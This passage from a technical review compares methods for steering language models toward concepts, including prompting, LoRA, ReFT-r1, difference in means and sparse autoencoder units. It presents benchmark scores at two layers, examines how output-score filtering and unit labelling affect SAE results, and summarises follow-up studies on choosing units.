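| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE units | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE units, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
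| SAE units, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original results, SAE units did worse than every method here, including the difference in means. With the filter, they beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and came fairly close to it at layer 20. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, measured against the original scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

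At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement appeared before the researchers applied any filter. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this. They repeated only the SAE test, so the other methods might also have improved under the new conditions.

The filter also excludes concepts whose units have low output scores from the average, while the other methods' scores still include every concept. For someone steering towards a particular word, the filter gives a useful warning that a unit won't work, but it doesn't supply a better one.

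Part of the SAEs' poor performance may come from the labels, because the concepts are automatic descriptions of what activates each unit, not of what it promotes. But SAEs also lagged behind at detecting concepts in text, where the difference in means was among the best methods. Some of the hardest test cases in that task used a related word in a different sense. For example, a detector for banks as businesses would have to ignore the bank of a river.

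In a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled units using the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A unit was labelled "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom in other posts. They then discarded units with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength for each unit. Steering with these units nearly matched LoRA's score but stayed below that of prompting. The result shows that an SAE contains some effective units with accurate labels, but not that a user could find one for any given concept, because the procedure picks the concepts that the SAE handles best.

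Other units may also be worth amplifying besides the one that best detects a concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing units only by how well their activations correlate with the desired behaviour makes steering worse than it could be. Units whose directions resembled that of a classifier trained to recognise the behaviour tended to be similarly effective. The SAE may have split one concept across some of these units, in which case amplifying a single unit uses only part of what the dictionary contains for that concept.
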